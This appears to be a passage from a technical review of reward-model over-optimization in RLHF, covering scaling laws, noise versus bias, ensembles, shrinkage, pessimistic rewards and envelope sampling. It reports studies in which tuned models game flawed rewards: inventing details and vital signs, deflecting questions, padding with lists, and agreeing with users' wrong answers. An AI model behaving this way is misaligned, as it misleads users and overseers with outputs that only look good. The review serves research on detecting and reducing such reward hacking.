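The curves peak at d = a/(2b) and d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which moves the peak to a larger d. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

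The coefficients give some information about the kind of error. In the Gaussian example with independent errors, the proxy and the true reward both rise in proportion to d, but the true reward rises only 80% as fast as the proxy. Gao and colleagues accordingly attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and a to selection for independent noise. Such errors don't explain the downturn, b. Errors with a larger spread on bad responses would produce it, but so would a bias toward some worthless feature, so the curves aren't enough to tell whether variance or bias is the cause.

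The experiments also provide limited evidence about KL regularization, because nearly all of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In the runs with a penalty, it worked like early stopping. Training settled at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without the penalty. The proxy reward at that divergence was higher, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was larger. That fits the theory, because the exponential tilt has the highest proxy reward of all policies with the same divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

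*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. Correcting the objective for length changed the tradeoff between win rate and divergence, but it didn't stop over-optimization and may have made it worse. A bias toward length therefore doesn't fully explain over-optimization, although other biases could explain the rest.

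### How gains grow with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For best-of-N selection, they varied N up to 8,192. For the exponential tilt, they reweighted the same 8,192 responses by exp(r̂/β), without training a policy.

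They propose that the gain in true reward grows like √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The formula takes the smaller of the two limits given earlier. Both limits describe picking the best of n independent Gaussian rewards, which is about σ_r√(2 log n) above the mean. A budget of K nats allows a choice among about exp(K) candidates, while M comparisons cover at most about 2pM responses that suit a given prompt, where p is the fraction of all responses that suit it.

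Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the limit. A developer with M comparisons can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them completely. The best suitable response in the ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow like log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimization.

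Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached at any N or β, then fitted several functions of M to these values. The table gives the share of the variation each function explains (R²) for some of the exponential-tilt runs.

| Proxy | Labels | √log M | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
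| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

Best-of-N gave nearly the same numbers. Growth is clearly logarithmic, but the results barely distinguish √log M from log M, especially for the smallest proxy. Either way, adding more comparisons helps little. If √log M is right, matching the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

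For the noisy runs, Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They drew the labels only once, so independent noise in the labels became fixed errors in the proxy. In theory, this noise lowers the constant factor but doesn't change the growth rate. The proof assumes that every response is compared with all the others in its set. With 300,000 comparisons, that would mean 773 comparisons for each of 774 responses, enough for most of the noise to average out. In the experiment, each response appeared in only one comparison, so the noise could average out only through what the proxy learned from similar responses. It is encouraging that the growth was still logarithmic under these conditions.

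This result is not evidence against noise-seeking, though. Bradley-Terry noise mostly flips labels between responses of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does little harm, and it doesn't make one recognizable kind of response noisier than another. R² also measures how well a curve fits, not how much the noise reduced reward. Finally, Aouad and colleagues used each proxy's best result, as judged by the gold model, so their law leaves out the reward lost when optimization continues past that peak.

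The theory also leaves them out, because the proxy in its proof is the expected true reward given the comparisons. The average proxy reward of any policy chosen from the data then equals its average true reward, so there is no winner's curse. The model explains why gains level off, but a decline has to come from proxies that differ from this expected reward.

### An entropy bonus instead of a reference policy

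Some methods drop the reference policy and instead reward the model for varied output. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus divided by response length, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results against reference summaries.

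With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at which KL-regularized training works well, the smaller model over-optimized at every bonus strength. At a tenth of that rate, well-behaved runs won 50–55% of comparisons, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning. But a run with no bonus won about 50%, so most of the improvement came from the low learning rate. The larger model never improved on its starting point, even with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ or a much tighter limit on the size of each update.

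An entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, so strange text no longer needs extra proxy reward to dominate the output, even though the reward model is least reliable on such text. In Çağatan and Akgün's runs, divergence from the original model kept growing almost linearly. The two models ended at nearly the same divergence, but only the larger one collapsed, so divergence alone doesn't predict the damage.

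Entropy rose in the over-optimized runs and fell in the good ones. Entropy measures how varied the model's responses are, not how uncertain their scores are, so this rise doesn't show that training favored noisy scores. Çağatan and Akgün also penalized entropy, which prevented over-optimization in the smaller model, but the larger one either stopped learning or over-optimized.

(They add that they could not reproduce the result that χPO, the method with a chi-squared penalty, stays stable over several passes through the data.)

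### Image models

Experiments on image generators usually have no gold model, so researchers train on one score and track others that the training doesn't use. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO for legible text or for correct composition, such as the right number of objects. Without a KL penalty, the text and composition scores rose steeply, but the images became noisy and blurred and scored lower on several preference models.

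GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images in each batch with the most "uncertain" rewards. To score an image's uncertainty, it counts how many other images in the batch that image beats on the proxy reward, then subtracts the average count under two auxiliary reward models. The score is high only when the proxy ranks an image much higher than the auxiliary models do, so an image that the proxy ranks much lower counts as certain even though the models disagree. The score is therefore a rough estimate of how much the proxy overrates an image rather than a measure of the reward's variance.

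The table shows the results after 2,000 steps of training for composition. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that the training didn't use, and diversity measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

| Method | Composition | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Penalty on all images, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
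| Selective penalty, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Selective penalty and diversity weighting | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The selective penalty kept the full gain in composition and avoided nearly two-thirds of the loss in HPSv3. The ordinary penalty avoided the entire HPSv3 loss but gave up much of the gain in composition. It is unclear how much of the selective penalty's result comes from choosing the right images, because GARDO also periodically resets the reference policy to the current model, which weakens the penalty, and the comparison has no run that penalizes a random tenth of the images. HPSv3 is a fairer test than two of the other "unseen" scores, aesthetics and ImageReward, which come from the same auxiliary models that select the images.

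He and colleagues also found that GRPO amplifies noise in the reward scores. Reward models often give nearly equal scores to similar images, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies meaningless differences. Removing the division raised HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91 in the composition task and from 8.11 to 8.32 in the text task. These improvements were small, and most of the damage remained.

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* introduces SQDF, which penalizes divergence for all images. The paper treats over-optimization as a loss of diversity and of the match between images and their prompts. In an experiment that rewarded aesthetics, methods that follow the reward's gradient without a KL penalty reached high scores, but diversity and prompt match fell sharply. At the same reward, SQDF kept both higher than these methods did, even when they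 were given a KL penalty.

Another experiment is more relevant to noise. It allowed only a limited number of queries to the true aesthetic score, so the model trained on a learned proxy plus a bonus for uncertainty. SEIKO, an earlier KL-regularized method, used the same kind of bonus.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Match to prompt (ImageReward) | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO, two versions | 7.49–7.80 | −1.69 to −1.08 | 0.24–0.32 |
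| SQDF, two versions | 7.87 | 1.10–1.14 | 0.53–0.54 |

Both methods included a bonus for uncertain rewards, but only SEIKO's images stopped matching their prompts, so a preference for uncertainty is evidently not enough to cause collapse. The experiment had no run without the bonus, so it can't show how much the bonus helped or hurt.

SQDF also gives less weight to the early denoising steps, where its estimate of the soft value is least accurate. Without this discount, the aesthetic score eventually rose higher, but the images became much less diverse and matched their prompts much less closely. This suggests that errors in estimating soft values can add to over-optimization even when the reward model stays the same.

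### Reward variance and training speed

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward variance" differently, to mean the variance of the scores across the responses that the current policy produces. This variance does not measure errors, and a perfect reward model can have a high or a low reward variance.

Razin and colleagues show that a low reward variance makes training slow. In the simplest case, each response has its own adjustable parameter, and the gradient of the mean reward with respect to that parameter is

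π(y) × (r̂(y) − mean reward).

If all likely responses have nearly the same score, every gradient is close to zero. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the mean reward by a fixed amount scales at least as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. High accuracy doesn't prevent this, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them.

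They tested this by fine-tuning a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and made a sixth that kept its exact ranking but moved the scores closer together.

| Reward model, on a common scale | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
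| Proxy trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward model raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first few epochs, some proxies even raised the true reward more than training on it directly did. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. With longer training, the order can change because the true reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may fall.

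None of this implies that noise helps. By the covariance rule from the earlier over-optimization example, the proxy reward under the exponential tilt rises with 1/β at a rate equal to its variance, and the true reward rises at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy. Independent errors add to the variance but not to the covariance, so they make only the proxy reward rise faster. One of the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested fits this pattern. It had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. Training on a proxy can raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself only if the proxy spreads good and bad responses further apart.

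### Separating variance from bias

The clearest recent experiments point to bias in the reward models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that each of its reward models overrated a different quality that it couldn't verify, and that the policies learned to produce it. Policies trained with one reward model invented specific details, while those trained with another deflected questions. Two generic remedies, a length penalty and an ensemble of reward models from different families, did not fix these flaws and lowered the judged quality of the responses.

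Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, then changed such biases deliberately. They retrained a reward model to give more or less reward for headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources. They retrained a placebo in the same way on the same pairs, but with labels that left its preferences unchanged. They then continued reinforcement learning from each of six partly trained policies, once with the placebo and once with each of eight edited reward models, for 54 runs in all.

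Before the runs, Wang and colleagues forecast how each feature's frequency would change. The forecast is proportional to the covariance between the feature and the change in reward, measured on responses the policy already produces. Under a rule fixed in advance, they excluded two of the edits because these made responses run to the length limit. For the other six, they correctly forecast the direction of all 20 changes that had the same predicted sign for every starting policy, and the forecasts explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps.

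This success shows that policies follow systematic errors closely, but the method doesn't account for variance. If an edit adds independent errors with mean zero to the rewards for one kind of response, the covariance between that kind and the change in reward is zero, and so is the forecast. The effect of variance appears only once training has made the overrated responses more common. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the forecasts for the first 30 steps ranked the edits almost perfectly by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward (a rank correlation of 0.94), but by step 200 the ranking had reversed. Any shift in the policy's responses could cause that reversal, even one unrelated to variance.

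Wang and colleagues never lowered the reward for lists of resources, because only 3% of responses had one and that share could hardly fall. A rare response's share has much more room to rise than to fall, which could lead fine-tuning to favor rare responses with noisy scores.

The experiment also suggests that variance has a weaker effect in practice than the exponential tilt implies. The policies' response to an edit leveled off at about half of what the tilt predicts, as if training had added roughly 0.0065 to the actual KL coefficient of 0.005. With this larger coefficient, a bias has 43% of its full effect on the log-odds, while independent Gaussian errors have only 19% because their effect depends on 1/β².

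Few experiments vary noise directly. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) added Gaussian noise of several sizes to the training rewards, and performance fell as the noise grew. But noise makes any learner worse, and this noise had the same spread for all responses, so the experiment can't show whether training favors responses with noisier rewards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which a policy chosen without considering the variance of the reward estimates has a 39% chance of doing worse than the initial policy, compared with 0.15% for a policy that takes the variance into account. This is a good argument for caution, but it concerns the risk of a bad outcome rather than the kind of response training favors.

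What is missing is an experiment that sets the variance of the errors while keeping the mean reward the same. It could combine a gold model with the placebo design:

1. Choose two kinds of response that the reference policy produces about equally often and that have the same distribution of gold rewards, such as answers with and without an analogy.
2. Divide one kind into many subtypes that a model can recognize, for example by the subject of the analogy. Give each subtype its own error with mean zero, and leave the scores of the other kind exact.
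3. Fine-tune once with these errors and once with all their signs reversed, then average the results. Any bias cancels out exactly.
4. Repeat with new errors, several values of σ and several values of β. For comparison, include runs with a shared bias and runs with fresh noise.

The subtypes matter because a language model rarely writes the same response twice. If every wording had its own error, the policy could not learn which wordings scored well, and the errors would act like noise drawn anew for each response.

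If fine-tuning favors noisy estimates, the noisy kind should become more common on average, more so with larger σ, and halving β should roughly quadruple the rise in its log-odds, as long as training gets close to the exponential tilt. Fresh noise should have no such effect. Fewer, larger subtypes should weaken the preference, and a single error shared by the whole kind should eliminate it.

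## Correcting the reward estimate and choosing what to label

A developer who knows roughly how large a reward model's errors are can correct the scores before tuning starts. One way is to average several estimates of the same reward. If K estimates have independent errors of equal size, their average has 1/K of the error variance. In the Gaussian example, where the errors have a standard deviation σ_ε of 0.5 and β is 0.5, the tuned model's average estimated reward exceeds its average true reward by σ_ε²/β = 0.5. Averaging four independent reward models reduces this gap to 0.125. But the developer must train and run all four, and each needs its own preference labels, because models trained on the same comparisons can learn the same labeling mistakes.

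### Shrinkage and calibration

Shrinkage works with a single reward model. If the average score is zero, the developer multiplies every score by

s = σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ_ε²),

which is the share of the score variance that reflects real quality. In the example s is 0.8, and tuning to the exponential tilt of the shrunken scores gives:

- mean shrunken score = s²(σ_r² + σ_ε²)/β = 1.6
- mean true reward = sσ_r²/β = 1.6
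- KL divergence = 1.6 nats

The promised and delivered values are therefore both 1.6 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.80. Without shrinkage, the promised value was 1.25 and the delivered value 0.75.

Shrinkage mainly makes the promised value accurate, since the delivered value rises by only 0.05. The mean true reward falls from 2 to 1.6. When all scores are equally noisy, multiplying them by 0.8 has the same effect on the policy as raising β from 0.5 to 0.625, so shrinkage doesn't improve the tradeoff between true reward and divergence. It does improve the tradeoff when some scores are noisier than others, because the noisier ones shrink more. The developer also needs to know s, and can estimate it with some trusted labels as the slope of a regression of those labels on the proxy scores.

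The shrunken score in this example is a posterior mean, the expected true reward given everything the developer has observed. Unbiased estimates are right on average over many possible datasets, but they have a winner's curse because tuning picks responses whose rewards happen to be overestimated in one particular dataset. A posterior mean avoids this by averaging over the true rewards consistent with that dataset. The policy is fixed given the dataset, so its expected true reward is the average of the posterior means of its responses. This is the promised value before subtracting the KL penalty, whichever policy the developer chose.

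The argument requires a correct prior and a correct model of the errors. Developers can't be sure of either, so they test calibration directly by checking that reference responses with a score of 1 have an average true reward of 1, and likewise for other scores. If the scores for a prompt pass this test at every level, they stay calibrated after the exponential tilt. The tilt multiplies the probability of all responses with the same score by the same factor, so the average true reward at each score doesn't change.

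In practice, the test can't cover the scores that matter most. Suppose that one reference response in 100,000 scores 1.5 and the rest score 0. A sample of 1,000 labeled responses has a 1% chance of including a high-scoring one. But at β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the weight of high-scoring responses by exp(15), about 3.3 million, so they make up 97% of the tuned model's output. Real training also departs from the exact tilt. Among responses with equal scores, it may favor those that are easy to learn, such as answers that follow a template, and the reward model may overrate those same responses.

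### The pessimistic effective reward

The optimistic effective reward, β log E[exp(r/β)], raises the score of an uncertain response. Hahami and colleagues derive its pessimistic version from the second adversary described earlier, which worsens the reward distribution p of a single response.

1. The adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q but incurs a penalty of β KL(Q‖p). The effective reward is the minimum of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) over all Q.
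2. Minimizing this expression is the same as maximizing E_Q[−r] − β KL(Q‖p). That is the KL-regularized objective with −r as the reward and p as the reference policy.
3. Its best value is the soft value, β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]. Reversing the sign gives the effective reward, −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The worst distribution is p reweighted by exp(−r/β). For a Gaussian, this gives the earlier expression μ − σ²/(2β′). Hahami and colleagues set β′ equal to the policy's β for simplicity.

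Developers often measure uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same response. Three common rules for combining the scores follow from the pessimistic formula. The effective reward approaches the mean of the scores as β grows, and the lowest score as β approaches zero. Expanding the formula up to the variance term gives the third rule, the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β).

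Stopping there can go badly wrong. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean score is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.36 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At moderate β, the variance formula corrects too little because it doesn't account for how lopsided the scores are. When β is less than 0.4, the formula's estimate falls below −2, the lowest score any of the ten models gave. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a value.

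They still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles. With five members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%, and the higher-order terms are even harder to estimate. The exact formula is also biased in small samples, which makes it too lenient on average.

### Canceling optimism or adding caution

Subtracting σ²/(2β) affects a raw score differently from a posterior mean. In an example with β = 0.5, the reference probability mass is split evenly between two groups of many responses, and the true rewards in each group have a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group and 2 in the second. The posterior means are therefore the raw scores multiplied by 0.8 and 0.2, respectively, and the posterior variances are 0.2 and 0.8.

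| Score used for tuning | Noisier half's share | Promised value | Delivered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.999 | 4.65 | −3.34 |
| Raw score − error variance/(2β) | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.13 |
| Posterior mean | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Posterior mean − remaining variance/(2β) | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Tuning on the raw scores puts almost all the probability on the noisier half of the responses. Subtracting the error variance divided by 2β from each score exactly cancels that half's advantage, and the estimated value drops to 1, the best value attainable with the true reward. But tuning still selects overrated responses within each half, so the actual value remains negative.

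The posterior mean gives the highest delivered value. It also reverses the preference for noise, because noisy scores are worse at identifying good responses and there is less to gain from moving toward the noisier half. This reversal involves no penalty for uncertainty. Subtracting the remaining variance adds one, which further reduces the noisier half's share and brings the promised value below the delivered value. The penalty slightly reduces delivered value if the developer's assumptions are right, but can increase it if the errors are larger than assumed.

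(Raw scores do give a higher mean true reward, 2.00 against 1.32, but at a divergence of 10.7 nats. With posterior means and β lowered to 0.37, the model reaches 2.00 with only 3.1 nats.)

### Experiments with ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the three ensemble rules in an experiment modeled on that of Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the true reward, and five much smaller proxies formed the ensemble. The researchers ran the main comparisons both with clean preference labels and with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between people.

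For best-of-N selection with N up to 12,500, all three rules improved the final true reward over a single proxy, by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Of the three, only the plain mean led to over-optimization, and only with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, taking the lowest score or penalizing variance reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it with no visible loss of reward. With a single proxy, preventing over-optimization required β = 0.2, which noticeably reduced the true reward.

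Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed. When training with noisy labels maximized the proxies' mean score, the variance between them grew about 2.5-fold, compared with only 20% when a variance penalty was added. This is consistent with training favoring noisy estimates, although any move away from the training data could also increase disagreement.

The penalty weight in that run was λ = 0.1. The theoretical value, λ = 1/(2β), is 50 at β = 0.01, so a far weaker penalty was enough. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning the weight freely may make up for poorly calibrated variances.

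The five proxies were trained on the same labels, including the wrong ones, and differed only in their random seeds. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined whether greater diversity helps. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five language models pretrained with different seeds. The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

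An ensemble of five reward models from different pretraining runs won 90% of comparisons with the untuned model on summaries of Reddit posts. An ensemble from a single pretraining run won 87.3%, and individual reward models averaged 85.3%. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the others. (The lowest score is meaningful only if the models use the same zero point. Preference training leaves that point open, so the researchers added a term that pulls the scores in each pair toward zero.)

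More diversity in the ensemble didn't prevent exploits that all its reward models scored highly. About 8% of the responses in a chat assistant's preference data were lists, but after tuning on the ensemble, about 50% of the model's responses were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and included fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can represent uncertainty near their training data, but far from it, all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

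### Errors that reward models share

Earlier, "shared errors" meant one mistake that affects many responses. Here the question is whether several reward models or judges make the same mistake about one response. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how such errors affect both the average score and the disagreement. Suppose J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Then

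- error variance of the mean score = σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J
- expected variance between the judges' scores = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The two always add up to σ², so for judges of a given accuracy, less disagreement means a less accurate average. For five judges with σ = 1:

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the mean | Variance between judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
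| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

At β = 0.5, dividing by 2β leaves these numbers unchanged, so the middle column is the bonus that a group of noisy responses gets from tuning on the mean score. The last column is the amount that a variance penalty subtracts. The penalty is four times the bonus when errors are independent, but less than a tenth of it when they are highly correlated.

If five judges all overrate long answers by one point, their scores look the same as they would if the judges were accurate and long answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so the developer needs outside evidence, such as an exact answer checker or human review.

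Using one stronger judge as the truth is risky, because that judge's random errors show up in the estimated error of every other judge and look like a shared mistake. Two outside measures solve this if their errors are independent. The developer estimates the judges' errors against each measure, then takes the covariance between the two sets of estimates so that the independent errors cancel. But suitable pairs are hard to find. Two reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

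They also tested five judges on 120 mathematics problems. A small model, whose attempts were correct only 3% of the time, wrote 32 candidate answers for each problem. With all five judges, the selected answer was correct 2.8 percentage points more often than with a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and the judges' scores overstated its quality by less. None of five more complex selection rules, including taking the lowest score and penalizing variance, reliably beat the plain mean. Selecting by the mean gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 37% for a perfect selector.

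If the errors of J judges have pairwise correlation ρ, the judges are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is at most 1/ρ. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In the Gaussian example, four such judges would reduce the gap between estimated and actual value from 0.5 to 0.33, while four independent judges would reduce it to 0.125.

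Other measurements also show that panels contain much less information than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they amounted to about 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten amounted to 3.51 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate shared errors. Pretraining separate models, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, helps somewhat but is expensive.

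### What pessimism costs

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even an ordinary ensemble uses more memory and computation. Other ways to measure uncertainty use less of both. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists methods that derive it from the parameters of a single reward model, and others that train a reward model to predict both a mean and a variance. However, the predicted variance largely reflects noise in the labels, so penalizing it may count against responses that people disagree about, even if the developer knows their average reward precisely.

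A larger drawback is losing good but unfamiliar responses. Suppose an unfamiliar answer has an expected reward of 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and a routine answer has a reward of 0 with no uncertainty. At β = 0.5, the unfamiliar answer's effective reward is 3 − 4 = −1, so it ranks below the routine one. The penalty grows as β falls. At β = 0.001, the coefficient that Brantley and colleagues use when they update their model, a standard deviation of 0.05 lowers the effective reward by 1.25 points under the variance formula, which is more than the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1.

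*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs cases where pessimism works and others where it fails completely. The paper's pessimistic rule gives each response the lowest reward assigned by any reward function consistent with the data. In one case, the rule picks out a response that is certain to be good. In another, it gives both candidates a reward of zero, so it can't identify the good one.

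Some methods penalize unusual responses instead of measuring uncertainty directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-N selection, with a penalty that should be small for responses typical of the reference policy and large for atypical ones. This may also penalize excellent responses that are atypical, a drawback the chi-squared penalty shares.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset made reasoning models exploit the reward more during later online training.

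### Labeling responses that tuning could make common

A developer who can afford some expert labels can find out which responses with uncertain rewards are good instead of penalizing all of them. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which responses to label to correct a judge model before tuning on it. Developers often label ordinary responses from the reference policy, but these rarely include the overrated responses that tuning would make common.

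In the earlier example, bad outputs make up 1% of reference responses. Suppose they come in 100 equally common kinds, and labeling one corrects the reward estimate only for its own kind. A developer who labels reference responses will need about 52,000 draws on average to see each kind at least once. If every draw produced a bad output, the average would be about 520, which is more than 100 because some draws repeat kinds that already have a label.

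Their method, envelope sampling, chooses responses by how common tuning might make them:

1. Consider every reward function that differs from the judge's scores by no more than a set amount. The true reward and the corrected judge should both be in this set.
2. For each of these functions, work out the exponential tilt and note how probable it makes each response.
3. Keep the highest probability that each response gets from any of the functions, and rescale these values so that they sum to one. The result is the envelope.

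Drawing responses for labeling from the envelope gives the best worst-case bound on lost value, because it minimizes the bound's coverage factor. A response's peak is the envelope's unscaled value at that response. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of a response's peak to its probability of being drawn for labeling. The average ratio over the draws is the sum of all the peaks, for any labeling distribution that can draw every response. The largest ratio is at least this average, and equals it only when all the ratios are equal. Only the envelope makes them equal, because its probabilities are proportional to the peaks.

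There is also a formula for the peaks. If a response has probability q after tuning on the uncorrected judge, its peak is

q / (q + (1 − q) exp(−d/β)),

where d is the largest error that the set allows for that response alone. Compared with the judge-tuned model, the envelope therefore gives more weight to rare responses. To sample from it, the developer draws responses from the judge-tuned model and accepts the rarer ones more often.

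In the model with K kinds of bad output, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that a number of labels proportional to K log K is enough under strong optimization, and that no other way of choosing responses can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. Labeling reference responses takes 1/ε times as many labels, where ε is the share of bad outputs. For the 100 kinds above, their result implies an average of at most about 1,050 draws.

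The researchers tested the method on a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge scored how complete each note was, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a specific blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. The judge gave it full marks. Another language model rewrote the judge's instructions using just eight labeled notes, and the researchers then tuned the note-writing model with the revised judge. The table shows the results after 128 updates, averaged over three runs.

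| Source of the labeled notes | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Reference policy | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Envelope | 0.658 | 1.0% |

The two labeling methods differed in quality by 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. A language model replaced physicians in labeling and evaluating the notes, so the evaluation would miss any mistake that the model shares with the judge.

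Labeling ordinary samples from the judge-tuned model may be enough. After 64 updates, 29 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs when the labeled notes came from the reference policy, compared with 4 when they came from the envelope and 1 when they came from the judge-tuned model. Quality was 0.589, 0.666 and 0.680, respectively. The envelope and the judge-tuned model shared 17 of their 24 labeled notes, so this experiment gives no evidence that the envelope's extra weight on rare responses helps.

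A second experiment had more labels and a known true reward. A model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before tuning and 37.7% of the time when exponentially tilted by the uncorrected judge's scores with β = 0.25.

| Source of the labeled answers | Errors after 256 draws | Draws needed to label all 116 answers |
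|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33.5% | more than 14,000 |
| Judge-tuned model | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

The envelope has a larger advantage when the judge overrates some bad outputs much more than others. In one simulation, the judge scored four bad outputs 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. Tuning concentrated on the first, so labeling samples from the judge-tuned model corrected only that one and left most of the loss. Labeling samples from the envelope removed nearly all of the loss within 64 draws. The judge-tuned model also rarely produces responses that the judge underrates, and the envelope restores some of their probability.

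The developer has to tune a model on the uncorrected judge to find out what to label, and has to guess how wrong the judge might be. The simulations took this error from the true reward. If the guess is large and β is small, sampling becomes impractical. Even with only five possible outputs, the simulation with unequal scores would have needed about 13 million draws from the judge-tuned model for each one it accepted. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that fine-tuning with a bonus for rare responses can produce the envelope instead, but so far only in problems small enough to list every output.
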